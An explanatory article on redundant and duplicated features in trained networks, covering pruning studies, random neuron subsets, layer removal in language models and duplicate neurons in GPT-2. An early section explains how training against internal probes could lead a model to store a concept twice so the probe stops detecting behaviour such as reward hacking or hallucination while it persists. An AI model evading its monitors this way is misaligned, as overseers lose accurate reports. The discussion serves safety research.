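# Redundant and duplicated features in trained neural networks

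## What would it mean for a network to hold the same concept twice?

A neural network is redundant when the same information is available from more than one part of it. Researchers have deleted many of a network's neurons with almost no loss of accuracy, disabled one component and seen others compensate, and found what looks like the same feature in layer after layer. Whether any of these findings means that a network holds one concept twice depends on what "twice" means, and researchers use the word "redundancy" for quite different things.

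### Neurons, directions and readouts

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It is made of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list. Each number in the output list is the activation of one neuron, and the whole list is the layer's activation vector. A simple neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero.

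Gradient descent sets a network's weights during training. It computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the network did on some examples, works out which way a tiny change to each weight would lower that loss, and moves all the weights a small step in that direction. Repeating this many times produces a trained network. The procedure doesn't specify where a piece of information should be stored or how many times it should occur. Two features that lower the loss equally well are equally good choices as far as training is concerned. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* when explaining why networks so often solve a task in a way nobody intended.

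A concept here is a property of the input or the world that a network distinguishes internally, such as whether a comment is toxic or whether a word starts with S. In both brains and artificial networks, it is more plausible that combinations of neurons represent concepts than that each concept has its own neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) traces the naive idea of one neuron per concept to the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, which began as a joke, and adds that even the famous Jennifer Aniston neuron responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star.

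The simplest combination is a direction, a vector **v** in a layer's activation space along which the concept's value varies. If **h** is the activation vector for some input, the concept's score on that input is the dot product **v** · **h**. One common way to find **v** for toxicity is to average the activations over toxic comments and subtract the average over harmless ones. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes two uses for such a direction. Probing measures the concept by projecting activations onto the direction, and steering changes the concept by moving activations along it.

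A probe is a small classifier trained to read a concept from activations. It is one kind of readout, which is any fixed function of the activations that gives the concept's value. A successful probe shows that the information is present. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers use ablation, replacing a component's output with zero, its average, or its value on another input and checking what changes.

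Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a model that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few active units, called latents, from a large dictionary. A latent may or may not match a feature, which is a property that the network itself represents.

Most of the evidence on language models concerns transformers, the architecture behind nearly all of them, and transformers have a peculiarity that bears directly on counting copies. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output and from which every later layer reads. After *L* layers the stream holds

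x_L = x_0 + f_1 + f_2 + … + f_L,

where x_0 encodes the input word and f_i is what layer *i* added. The stream does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it.

### Why a second copy would matter

Most training rewards depend on a network's output, but some now depend on its internal activations. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open language model, to spot invented factual claims and to grade the model's attempts to retract or correct them. They then used the grading probes' scores as part of the reward in reinforcement learning. The resulting model, run with the monitoring probes, was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original. During training, the reward probes ran on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so updates to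 the model being trained could not alter the representation the probes read.

Without that precaution, the reward is read from the same network that is being trained. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a forum essay, distinguishes two ways of doing this. A developer can add the probe's score to the loss and differentiate through it, which gives gradient descent direct information on how to change the score. Or the developer can add the score to the reward in reinforcement learning, where no gradient passes through the probe. Both methods push the weights towards a better score, and the score can improve because the probe stops detecting the behaviour, even though the behaviour remains. Another essay, *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, gives a mechanical reason to worry about the differentiable version. Its example is reward hacking, a complicated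 behaviour with representations throughout the model. The probe reads only one direction, and gradient descent can rotate one representation slightly much more easily than it can rebuild a large circuit.

If the network also uses the concept for other tasks, distorting the concept increases the ordinary task loss, so training on that loss counteracts the distortion. This capability entanglement might keep the concept accurate, and therefore the readout too.

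A second copy would remove the protection, because the network could keep using one copy for prediction while the other took whatever values increased the reward, with no loss of performance on its tasks. Toxicity shows why training might favour a second copy. Fel and colleagues distinguish relying on a concept from expressing it. A model that refuses a harmful request has to recognise the harm, though it should not write anything harmful itself. A penalty on an internal toxicity score can easily weaken the model's ability to recognise toxic text as well as its tendency to write it. If the model encodes toxicity only once, the penalty and the need to recognise toxic text pull the same weights in opposite directions, a conflict that a second encoding could avoid. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a simpler example, in which a developer penalises the direction that represents "cat" and the network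 learns to store "cat" somewhere else.

### Five things that pass for duplication

The simplest case is a pair of neurons in one layer whose activations almost match on every input. If both output the value *a*, and a neuron in the next layer gives them weights u₁ and u₂, it receives (u₁ + u₂)*a*, the same input it would get from one neuron with the combined weight. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) cites earlier work in which wide networks formed groups of such neurons, differing only by small perturbations. Two neurons that share a description are not duplicates in this sense unless their activations also match. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) offers a score for how similar two neurons are in meaning, but cautions that similar neurons may still do different jobs. For example, the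 stripes of a zebra and of a striped boarfish are semantically close, but a model that tells the two animals apart may treat them very differently.

A code spread over many neurons can look like large-scale duplication. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) randomly picked 20% of the neurons in the penultimate layer of ResNet50, an image classifier. A linear probe on those neurons alone classified images from CIFAR10, a standard ten-class test, with an accuracy within 5% of a probe on the full layer, and different random picks did about equally well. They also found that a random set of *k* neurons did about as well as the *k* directions along which the layer's activations vary most. So the variation that matters seems to occupy rather few dimensions, with each neuron carrying its own mixture of them, and enough mixtures recover the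 whole, just as enough equations determine a few unknowns. Two separate sets of neurons can then each suffice for a probe, even though the layer isn't divided into separate copies.

Spreading a code across neurons also doesn't guarantee redundancy. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) mentions a binary code in which four neurons distinguish 16 stimuli. This code is as spread out as possible, but it has no spare capacity, so losing any one neuron leaves the 16 stimuli in eight indistinguishable pairs.

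A backup computation uses different weights from the main one and contributes little while the main one functions. When an experimenter ablates the main component, later components restore part of its effect within the same forward pass (a single run from input to output). This is usually called self-repair. It is closer to a second copy of the concept than a spread-out code is, but the later components may restore only the end result, such as a higher probability for the right next word, without encoding the concept a second time.

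In a transformer, a single signal carried forward can also look like several copies. Suppose that a toxicity probe succeeds at layer 10 and that fresh probes succeed at every layer up to 25. All sixteen probes may be reading one vector that layer 10 added to the residual stream and no later layer removed. To count copies, an experimenter has to count independent writes to the stream by ablating the write at layer 10 and checking which later probes still succeed. A vector does not necessarily persist, however. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words) clear space in the stream by writing the negative of what is already there. A reading that fails and then returns several layers later would therefore be more interesting than an unbroken run of successes.

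Finally, an analysis tool may return several units for one feature. A sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary can produce a handful of narrow latents where a smaller one produced a single broad latent, even though the network itself is unchanged. The extra latents may reveal some of the feature's inner structure, but their number alone is not a count of anything the network stores.

### Three tests, tried on toxicity

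A duplicate that would undermine a reward is a separable copy, which must pass three tests. In the reading test, a probe can recover the concept from the copy alone, without access to the other encoding. In the removal test, the copy still supports the behaviour that depends on the concept after an experimenter ablates the other encoding. In the training test, training can change one encoding without changing the other.

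A researcher might suspect that a language model used to flag toxic forum comments has two encodings of toxicity, A and B, at the same layer. For the reading test, the researcher removes B from the activations and trains a probe on what remains of A, then does the reverse. If both probes work on new comments, the information is redundant in the sense of partial information decomposition, which *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle* describes. This scheme divides the information that several parts of a network carry about a target into three kinds: unique, which only one part carries; redundant, which each part carries on its own; and synergistic, which is available only from the parts together.

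Two probes can mostly agree on ordinary data even if one has learned to detect toxicity and the other swear words, so the test comments have to include polite threats and friendly profanity. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) uses paired contexts in its toxicity data to separate toxic intent from surface keywords. Astral Codex Ten raises the same difficulty about cats, since a model might have separate directions for cats in biology, cats as pets and cats as a metaphor. Those would be related concepts, and finding all three would not show that the network holds any one of them twice.

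Passing the reading test does not imply passing the other two. Palit and colleagues, for example, traced which internal features of the language model Gemma-2-2B fed a toxicity probe and which fed the model's choice of next word. Ablating the features that fed only the probe lowered the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Ablating the features that fed only the next word changed the word every time but lowered the score only to 101.8.

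The experiment shows that a network can carry a readable concept that a given output does not depend on, but not that it holds a second encoding of toxicity that does the same job for the output. In the kind of prompt at issue, a harassment report quotes a toxic comment and continues "The platform…", to which the model may safely add "removed". The model could get that word from the phrase "harassment report" without using the comment's toxicity. Some features did feed both the probe and the output, and ablating them cut the score to 36.5 and changed the word in 38% of cases.

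A proper removal test needs a behaviour that depends on toxicity, such as the moderator's flag. Ablating either A or B alone should leave the flagging largely intact, while ablating both should destroy it. The joint effect should then far exceed the sum of the separate effects.

Researchers also use the word redundancy when ablating features together has less effect than the sum of ablating each alone. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports this pattern in Geneformer, a transformer for single-cell biology. For features from the same biological pathway, the ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the individual effects was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples, and no combination exceeded the sum. The paper takes this as a sign that each feature carries a redundant copy of the information. The features' effects do overlap, but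 if two features could fully replace each other, removing either one would do almost nothing and removing both would do a great deal, which gives a ratio above one. A ratio below one fits features that act in sequence at least as well, since removing any one of them already does most of the damage.

For the training test, the researcher penalises the readout of A and then examines B. The strength of the evidence depends on how B is examined. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes training against toxicity probes and three attempts to keep detection accurate afterwards: training against an ensemble of probes, holding some probes out of training, and fitting new probes after training. If a held-out probe on B stays accurate while the probe on A fails, that is evidence that the network held the concept twice, provided that B had already passed the other two tests. A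 new probe that finds toxicity after training is much weaker evidence, because B may have been there all along or A may have moved.

A concept's encoding can move during training. Fel and colleagues trained an image model to classify birds without relying on the background. They applied a penalty along the direction that originally encoded the background and kept that direction fixed, but the encoding drifted away from it during training. The model ended up with one encoding in a new place, rather than a separable second copy. A reward still computed from the old direction would have been just as wrong as if there had been two copies.

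A small calculation shows what the training test adds to the removal test. Let *t* be 1 for a toxic comment and 0 for a harmless one, and let all weights be positive. Suppose first that the two encodings arise separately, h_A = *a·t* and h_B = *b·t*. A penalty of λ·h_A, differentiated through the readout, has gradient λ*t* with respect to *a* and zero with respect to *b*. Training on this penalty lowers *a* and leaves *b* unchanged, so B passes the training test. If the moderator's flag depends on the sum h_A + h_B, the task loss will even increase *b* to compensate for the lower *a*.

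Suppose that both encodings draw on one earlier computation, *m* = *w·t*, so that h_A = *a·m* and h_B = *b·m*. An experimenter can still read B alone, and ablating A still leaves B intact. But the penalty now has a gradient of λ*at* with respect to the shared weight *w*, and a fall in *w* weakens B too, unless the task loss prevents that fall. The more the rest of the network depends on *m*, the more strongly the task loss opposes changes to *w*, and the more of the change falls on *a* instead. When most of it falls on *a*, the readout of A drops toward zero while the model continues to distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones through B.

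## How much of a trained network can be removed without loss?

The oldest evidence of redundancy comes from pruning, which means deleting parts of a trained network, usually to make it smaller or faster. Researchers have found that they can delete a large share of the weights, neurons, attention heads and even layers before a test score falls much. The remaining network may hold a copy of whatever they deleted. It is also possible that the network never used the deleted part, that the test didn't depend on it, or that the information was spread across so many neurons that any large enough remainder still contains it.

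Early work removed individual weights. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), LeCun, Denker and Solla used second derivatives of the loss to estimate how much deleting each weight would increase the loss, and found that they could delete at least half the weights of a well-functioning network without making it worse. In their work on the lottery ticket hypothesis (2019), Frankle and Carbin pruned small image classifiers, reset the remaining weights to their values from before training, and trained the networks again. Networks with less than a fifth of the original weights matched the accuracy of the full ones. The removed weights had therefore contributed little even during training, apart from helping to show which ones to keep. This is at least as consistent with unused capacity as with duplicated features.

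Larger parts turned out to be unnecessary too. Voita and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of the 48 attention heads in the encoder of an English–Russian translation model and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a translation score out of 100. Dalvi and colleagues (2020) pooled the neurons from all layers of two language models, BERT and XLNet, and judged 85% of them redundant. For a particular task, they could remove at least 92%. Because they selected which neurons to keep, their result doesn't show whether the useful information was in only a few neurons or in nearly all of them.

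### Random subsets of one layer

Nanda and colleagues left the choice of neurons to chance and kept to a single layer, usually the penultimate one. They defined a layer's diffused redundancy as

DR = 1 − f\*/N,

where N is the number of neurons in the layer and f\* is the smallest f that satisfies

(1/|M_f|) · Σ T(m)/T(full) ≥ δ, summing over all m in M_f.

M_f is the set of all subsets of f neurons, T(m) is the test accuracy of a probe trained on subset m, and T(full) is the test accuracy of a probe trained on the whole layer. The researcher chooses the tolerance δ. A layer of N neurons has 2^N subsets, so the average was estimated from five random subsets at each of a few sizes.

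With δ = 0.9, they could discard these shares of the penultimate layer in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

| Network | Neurons in layer | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ViT S-32 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
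| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 95% | 80% | 50% | 95% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

A tolerance of 0.9 is generous. If the full layer gives 90% accuracy, a subset passes at 81%, with nearly twice as many errors. In the ResNet50 row, about 205 of the 2,048 neurons, chosen at random, are enough for CIFAR10, while Flowers takes about 1,640. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the number of classes may explain the difference, since CIFAR100 and Flowers have 100 and 102 classes, against 10 for CIFAR10 and 37 for Pets. The number of neurons needed depends on the task as well as the layer, so it doesn't measure how many times the layer stores anything.

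Nanda and colleagues also computed centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs. Two random picks of 20% of the ResNet50 layer had a CKA of about 0.8. The results hardly changed from one dataset to another, although probe accuracy changed a great deal, so CKA alone would not have shown the difference between datasets.

How much can be removed from text embeddings, the vectors that language models produce for search and classification, also depends on the task. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites a finding by Takeshita and colleagues that randomly removing up to half of the dimensions does only minor damage to retrieval and classification. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that two models lost very little classification accuracy when cut to eight dimensions,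 0.2% of the original number. On retrieval, where the vector has to separate one document from many similar ones, scores fell steadily as dimensions were removed. Sorting texts into a few categories takes only a few numbers, so the other dimensions may hold a lot of information that a classification test doesn't measure.

Average accuracy can also hide large losses in a few classes. Nanda and colleagues found that accuracy was almost uniform across classes when all neurons were present. As they dropped neurons, a few classes accounted for most of the loss in accuracy, and with the smallest subsets the probe predicted the same class for almost every input. They measured this inequality with the Gini index, which economists use for incomes, and it rose on every dataset and for every model. A concept that matters for only a few classes could therefore disappear while overall accuracy stays high.

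This redundancy seems to require spare width. In their experiments, it faded when they narrowed ResNet50's penultimate layer and retrained the network, and a version with eight neurons needed nearly all of them. *Shannon observables* (2025), which measures information directly, found a similar effect in an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. A wider bottleneck carried more redundant information and depended less on particular neurons.

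Nanda and colleagues next tried two training methods that they expected to increase diffused redundancy. Dropout turns off random neurons during training, which should force a network to keep the same information in several places. DeCov adds a penalty when neurons' activations correlate. Dropout had almost no effect at strengths from 0.1 to 0.8, and DeCov had almost none at the one strength they tried. The DeCov result is at best suggestive evidence against duplicate neurons as the explanation, because duplicates correlate strongly and the penalty should have broken them up.

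A code spread across many neurons explains most of these results. If each neuron were just an arbitrary mixture of a few underlying quantities, though, *k* random mixtures of the whole layer should work about as well as *k* neurons. Nanda and colleagues tested this, and the random mixtures did clearly worse. Individual neurons are therefore more useful than arbitrary mixtures, even though no particular neuron is indispensable.

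All these probes learned new weights for each subset. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) sets a harder test by zeroing all but a random chunk of the final hidden layer and using the network's own output weights without retraining. Above a threshold size, a chunk of *w* neurons performed like a complete network whose final layer had width *w*, and its error fell roughly as 1/√*w*. The thesis calls such chunks clones.

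Each chunk seems to hold its own noisy estimate of the answer, although the name suggests copies. As chunks are added, the error keeps falling at the same rate as the error of an average over more and more independent measurements. If the chunks held identical information, adding a second chunk to the first would not reduce the error. All the chunks take input from the same earlier layers, so they might well fail the training test.

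The repetition may originate in the input data. According to *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024), many separate components of an image, such as different bands of spatial frequency, each predict the label. A trained network's features keep part of this overlap. For example, one group of neurons could identify a cat by its outline and another by its fur, without either group copying the other.

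### Removing whole layers from a language model

The residual stream makes it easy to cut a layer out of a transformer, because the stream still passes to the next layer, just without the removed layer's output added to it. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models kept over 80% of their accuracy on classification benchmarks after losing 20 to 25% of their layers. These benchmarks only require a model to give the right answer a higher probability than the other options on a fixed list.

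Shrestha and colleagues removed 25% of the layers from several open models and fine-tuned them on answers that the unpruned models had written. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then kept nearly 90% of its original score on classification but only 63.4% on tasks where it had to write out a solution or a summary. The gap persisted when they gave the models every advantage on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by retraining all the remaining weights on problems of the same kind:

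| Model | Unpruned | Pruned and retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen | 89.4% | 65.2% |
| Mistral | 46.1% | 11.3% |

Small errors that accumulate over a long answer could explain some of this. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes ten steps correctly about 90% of the time, but at 95% per step the figure drops to 60%. To separate this effect from a loss of ability, Shrestha and colleagues tested models on sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, whose answer is a single token. Average accuracy over three models fell from 72.5% to 29% after pruning and recovered only to 51.1% after fine-tuning, so pruning had damaged arithmetic itself. For example, one pruned model working through a word problem calculated 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192.

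The damage was also quite specific. Removing layer 23 from Qwen sharply increased unbalanced parentheses in its code, while summarisation stayed largely stable under most single-layer removals. A researcher who tested only summaries would have wrongly concluded that many of these layers were redundant.

Even classification scores overstate how much ability a pruned model keeps. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, removed seven of the 32 layers from LLaMA3.1-8B without any fine-tuning, and average accuracy over six benchmarks dropped from 75.9% to between 57% and 62%, depending on how they chose the layers. On one of the benchmarks, WinoGrande, where each question has two options and guessing scores 50%, the accuracy of one pruned version fell from 74.6% to 55.4%. By the usual measure, the model kept 74% of its score, but it kept only 22% of its margin over guessing.

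### The same layer can look redundant or essential

Kim and colleagues argue that redundancy isn't a fixed property of a layer. The most redundant set of layers of a given size is the one whose removal least increases the loss on some dataset, so changing the loss function or the dataset can change which set is most redundant.

Kim and colleagues compared two measures for choosing which layers to remove. One was perplexity on C4, a collection of web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it is lower when a model predicts text better. The other was the margin by which a model scored correct answers to commonsense questions above incorrect ones. Choosing by perplexity removed mostly contiguous blocks in the middle and later part of the network, while choosing by answer margin removed more widely scattered layers. The measures differ in both the loss and the data,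 and the study didn't vary these separately, so it isn't clear which matters more.

When nine layers were removed from Qwen3-8B using the simplest search method, the model pruned by perplexity had an average perplexity of 32 on three text collections, compared with 16 for the intact model. The model pruned by answer margin had a perplexity of about 54,000, so it had practically lost the ability to predict text. Yet the two pruned models scored almost the same on the multiple-choice benchmarks, 54.7% and 53.3%. Someone who looked only at those scores would conclude that the two sets of nine layers were about equally dispensable.

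*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) removed 25% of LLaMA3-8B using layer scores computed on different datasets. Scores from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, carried over well to most other tasks, but scores from C4, a collection of general web text, could lead to severe losses elsewhere. General web text is apparently not a neutral basis for choosing which layers to remove.

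Whether a layer appears redundant also depends on how similarity is measured. Block Influence, a popular measure, rates a layer as redundant if the vectors that leave it point in nearly the same direction as those that enter, but a small change in direction may still matter. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) used Block Influence to choose three layers to remove from Llama-3.1-8B, and perplexity rose by 490%. Removing three layers chosen at random raised it by only 40%.

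In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors entering every pair of layers. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was about 0.45 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.62 for Qwen3-8B. The similarity was mostly between nearby layers in Llama but extended across the network in Qwen. Yun and colleagues caution that similar vectors needn't mean the layers perform the same function. Each layer adds only a little to a running sum, so the vectors would be similar even if every layer added something new.

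Garcia proposes two tests based on the model's output instead. The replacement test copies one layer's weights over another's, so one function runs twice and the other doesn't run. The interchange test swaps the positions of two layers, so both still run. Garcia measures how much each change shifts the model's next-word probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities stay the same.

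In both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, different layers did well on the interchange and replacement tests. On Qwen3-8B, removing three layers that did well on interchange (15, 17 and 20) raised perplexity by 10.2%, while removing three that did well on replacement (28, 31 and 32) raised it by 48.1%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the increases were about equal, at 40.3% for interchange and 39.1% for replacement. Neither test can substitute for the other, and how much the choice of test affects perplexity depends on the model.

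Deeper layers are not always the easiest to remove, though they are commonly believed to be. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, removed layers one at a time from Qwen2.5-72B and LLaMA-3.3-70B. The first few layers were essential, but after those, removing a deeper layer generally did more harm than removing a shallower one. They also trained two networks on the same data but arranged normalisation, the step that rescales activations, differently in each. Removing shallow layers did much more harm in one than in the other, so this kind of redundancy depends partly on the architecture.

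### Telling a copy from other removable parts

Removing parts together can distinguish some explanations that removing one part cannot. If a part A is unused, Δ(A) is near zero, and removing A along with another part does no more damage than removing the other part alone. If A has a copy, as in the removal test, heavy damage comes only from removing both. With a spread-out code, the damage depends mainly on how many neurons are removed and hardly at all on which ones. If the test doesn't depend on A, the results are the same as if A were unused, and only a different test can tell the two cases apart.

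CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, probably has unused capacity. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) identifies noise directions in the embeddings of CLIP and similar models. Removing them did not affect how accurately the models classified ImageNet photographs, whereas removing the same number of random directions usually lowered accuracy. Copies of useful directions would carry information about the images, so the noise directions are probably not duplicates. They may still matter for tasks other than classification.

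Copies of single neurons are easier to look for, because two neurons with the same incoming weights and bias compute the same activation. Ayinde, Inanc and Zurada (2019), in *On Correlation of Features Extracted by Deep Neural Networks*, grouped the neurons in each layer by the cosine similarity of their incoming weights and counted all but one in each group as redundant. In classifiers of handwritten digits, the count grew almost linearly with layer width and also increased with depth. A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons had no pair with a similarity above 0.4, but in a network with four such layers, many pairs reached 0.9.

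Similarity between neurons' weight vectors is much more direct evidence of duplication than any pruning result, but it depends heavily on the threshold. Ayinde and colleagues ran some of their comparisons at a cosine similarity of 0.5, where two weight vectors can be 60 degrees apart, and few people would call those the same feature. At 0.9 the angle is about 26 degrees, which is close but not identical.

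The evidence that whole layers are copies of each other is weak. Garcia removed layers 5 and 15 from GPT-2-Medium, a small language model. Removing them separately raised perplexity by 5.1% and 5.4%, and removing both raised it by 11.8%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so independent effects would multiply, giving 10.8%. Removing layer 13 as well, which raised perplexity by 6.5% on its own, brought the total increase to 22.3%, compared with 18.0% for independent effects. The combined increases are larger than independent effects would give, as they would be if the layers were copies, but only slightly, and removing each layer alone already did noticeable harm. Garcia attributes the excess to each removal disturbing the input to later layers and making the next removal more harmful, which can happen without copies.

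The replacement test comes closest to measuring whether two layers do the same thing, but its results don't match which layers can be removed. Layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2-Medium were the best match of all 276 pairs, yet removing layer 5 hurt the model almost as much as removing layer 15, which wasn't in any of the ten closest pairs. Two layers can apply much the same function and both be useful if the network gains from applying it twice. A layer can also be nearly dispensable when no other layer can substitute for it. In Qwen3-8B, removing layer 17 raised perplexity by only 2.5%, although no pair that Garcia tested came under the threshold for even a conditional match.

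However, layers are a coarse unit for detecting duplicated features. Two layers could differ in almost everything they compute and still both write a toxicity score to the residual stream. Swapping or deleting whole layers would mix the effect of that shared score with the effects of everything else they compute. Deletion may also understate what a part ordinarily contributes, because other parts can compensate for its loss (self-repair).

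## Why does training produce duplicate neurons?

Besides the similar neurons in Ayinde and colleagues' digit classifiers, other researchers have found apparent duplicates in larger image classifiers and in the language model GPT-2. The causes they discuss include two common training techniques, weight decay and dropout, and simple arithmetic shows what each can and can't do.

### Clone groups in wide image classifiers

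*Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, 2021) reports that the last hidden layer of a wide classifier tends to split into groups of neurons that all carry the same information. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* also describes these groups, called clones. A random chunk of neurons began to behave as a clone once it contained about 50 neurons in a network that judged whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, 100 in a network trained on CIFAR10, and 200 in one trained on CIFAR100. The layers had 512, 512 and 1,024 neurons respectively, enough for about ten, five and five clones.

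Doimo and colleagues also fitted a linear map from each chunk's activations to those of the whole layer, to check whether clones share more than their accuracy. For chunks above the threshold size, the map reproduced the layer's activations almost perfectly, and the small remaining errors were almost uncorrelated across neurons. Smaller chunks gave larger errors that were correlated across neurons, because a feature missing from the chunk affects many neurons at once.

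But a clone is a group of neurons, and information spread across many neurons could produce these results without any two neurons matching. Doimo and colleagues estimate that the CIFAR10 layer's activations vary along only about 12 dimensions, far fewer than the 100 neurons in a clone. The clones are therefore good evidence that information repeats across the layer, but much weaker evidence that individual neurons are duplicated.

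One possible explanation is that a network first uses extra neurons to learn new features of the data. Once it has learned all the useful features, additional neurons copy them instead of fitting noise in the training examples, and averaging over the copies makes the predictions more accurate. This agrees with theoretical work on networks with one hidden layer and unlimited data, where the best solutions duplicate the key features.

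Clones appeared only in networks that were trained with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and that fit their training data perfectly. A network of the same width trained on CIFAR10 without weight decay did not form clones. In one CIFAR10 run, the chunks' errors became steadily less correlated until epoch 160 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when the full network stopped making training errors. Over the next 20 epochs or so, the larger chunks reached zero training error on their own.

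A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet had no clones, even with 8,192 neurons in its last layer. A subset of 4,096 neurons, half the layer, could not reconstruct the rest. The network's other layers were too narrow for it to fit its data, and it misclassified about 8% of the training images. Widening the last layer alone did not produce clones, so they seem to require a network with more capacity than its task needs.

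### Duplicate neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, came across duplicates while looking for something else. They compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights, and searched for neurons that respond to the same text in all five. They measured each neuron's correlation with its best match in every other version, over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and subtracted the correlation that random mixtures of neurons would give. A neuron counted as universal if the difference averaged more than 0.5. They ran the same search on Pythia-160M, a language model from another family:

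| Model | Neurons per layer | Dropout rate | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3,072 | 0.1 | 4.16% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4,096 | 0.1 | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | 3,072 | 0 | 1.26% |

Many of the universal neurons seemed to have duplicates within the same model. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. Universal neurons of the most common type respond to a single word or part of a word, and they often had many near-duplicates, mostly in the first two layers. Some letters also had several neurons each.

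This surprised them, because one neuron with twice the output weight could do the work of two. They list five possible explanations:

- Weight decay might favour spreading a computation over several neurons.
- Dropout might do the same.
- Some of the neurons might be leftovers that were useful earlier in training.
- The neurons might agree only on common features and respond to different sets of rare ones.
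- Each neuron might compute the same feature with its own independent error, so that together they give a better estimate.

Evidence from the weights favours the last two explanations. When Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons by their incoming and outgoing weights, they found very few literal duplicates, although universal neurons resembled each other more than other neurons did. Some apparent duplicates also behaved differently from each other. For example, several neurons might all respond to "an" but differ in how strongly they respond to it as a separate word, at the start of a longer word, or in the middle of one. A toxicity feature could easily look duplicated for the same reason if two neurons both responded to common insults but only one also responded to threats.

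The evidence for independent errors comes from neurons in late layers that adjust the probability of the next token. Several neurons raise the probability of a year between 1700 and 2050, and several others lower it. Those that lower it are active far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that the model combines many imperfect estimates into a better one. Exact copies would not improve the estimate. If each estimate has an error variance of 1, averaging four with independent errors reduces the variance to 1/4, but averaging four identical estimates leaves it at 1.

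### Weight decay makes splitting free

A small example shows whether weight decay favours copies. Take a neuron with one input *x*, an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 2. It uses the ReLU function, relu(*z*), which equals *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. The neuron contributes

2 · relu(2*x*) = 4 · relu(*x*),

and its weight-decay cost is 2² + 2² = 8. Now replace it with two neurons whose input and output weights are all √2. Each contributes √2 · relu(√2*x*) = 2 · relu(*x*), so together they compute the same function. Each costs 2 + 2 = 4, so the total cost is still 8.

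No other split has a lower penalty. Suppose that several neurons have positive input weights aᵢ and output weights bᵢ. Together they compute (Σ aᵢbᵢ) · relu(*x*), so the products aᵢbᵢ must add up to 4. Since (aᵢ − bᵢ)² can't be negative, aᵢ² + bᵢ² is at least 2aᵢbᵢ, and the total penalty is at least 2 × 4 = 8. Any number of neurons can reach this minimum if each has equal input and output weights. The split can even be uneven: one neuron with both weights at √3 and another with both at 1 have a total penalty of 6 + 2 = 8. Weight decay therefore neither encourages nor discourages duplicate neurons in ReLU networks.

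GPT-2 differs slightly because its neurons use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. Doubling the input weight of a GELU neuron changes the shape of its response as well as the size, so a change in input weight can't simply be offset by a change in output weight. If the right shape requires an input weight of 1 and the next layer needs a total output weight of 3, the sum of squared weights is 1² + 3² = 10 for one neuron and 3 × (1² + 1²) = 6 for three copies with an output weight of 1 each. Six copies would bring the sum back up to 7.5, so duplication reduces it only up to a point. The first explanation Gurnee and colleagues list could therefore be right for neurons that need large output weights, though their data don't test it.

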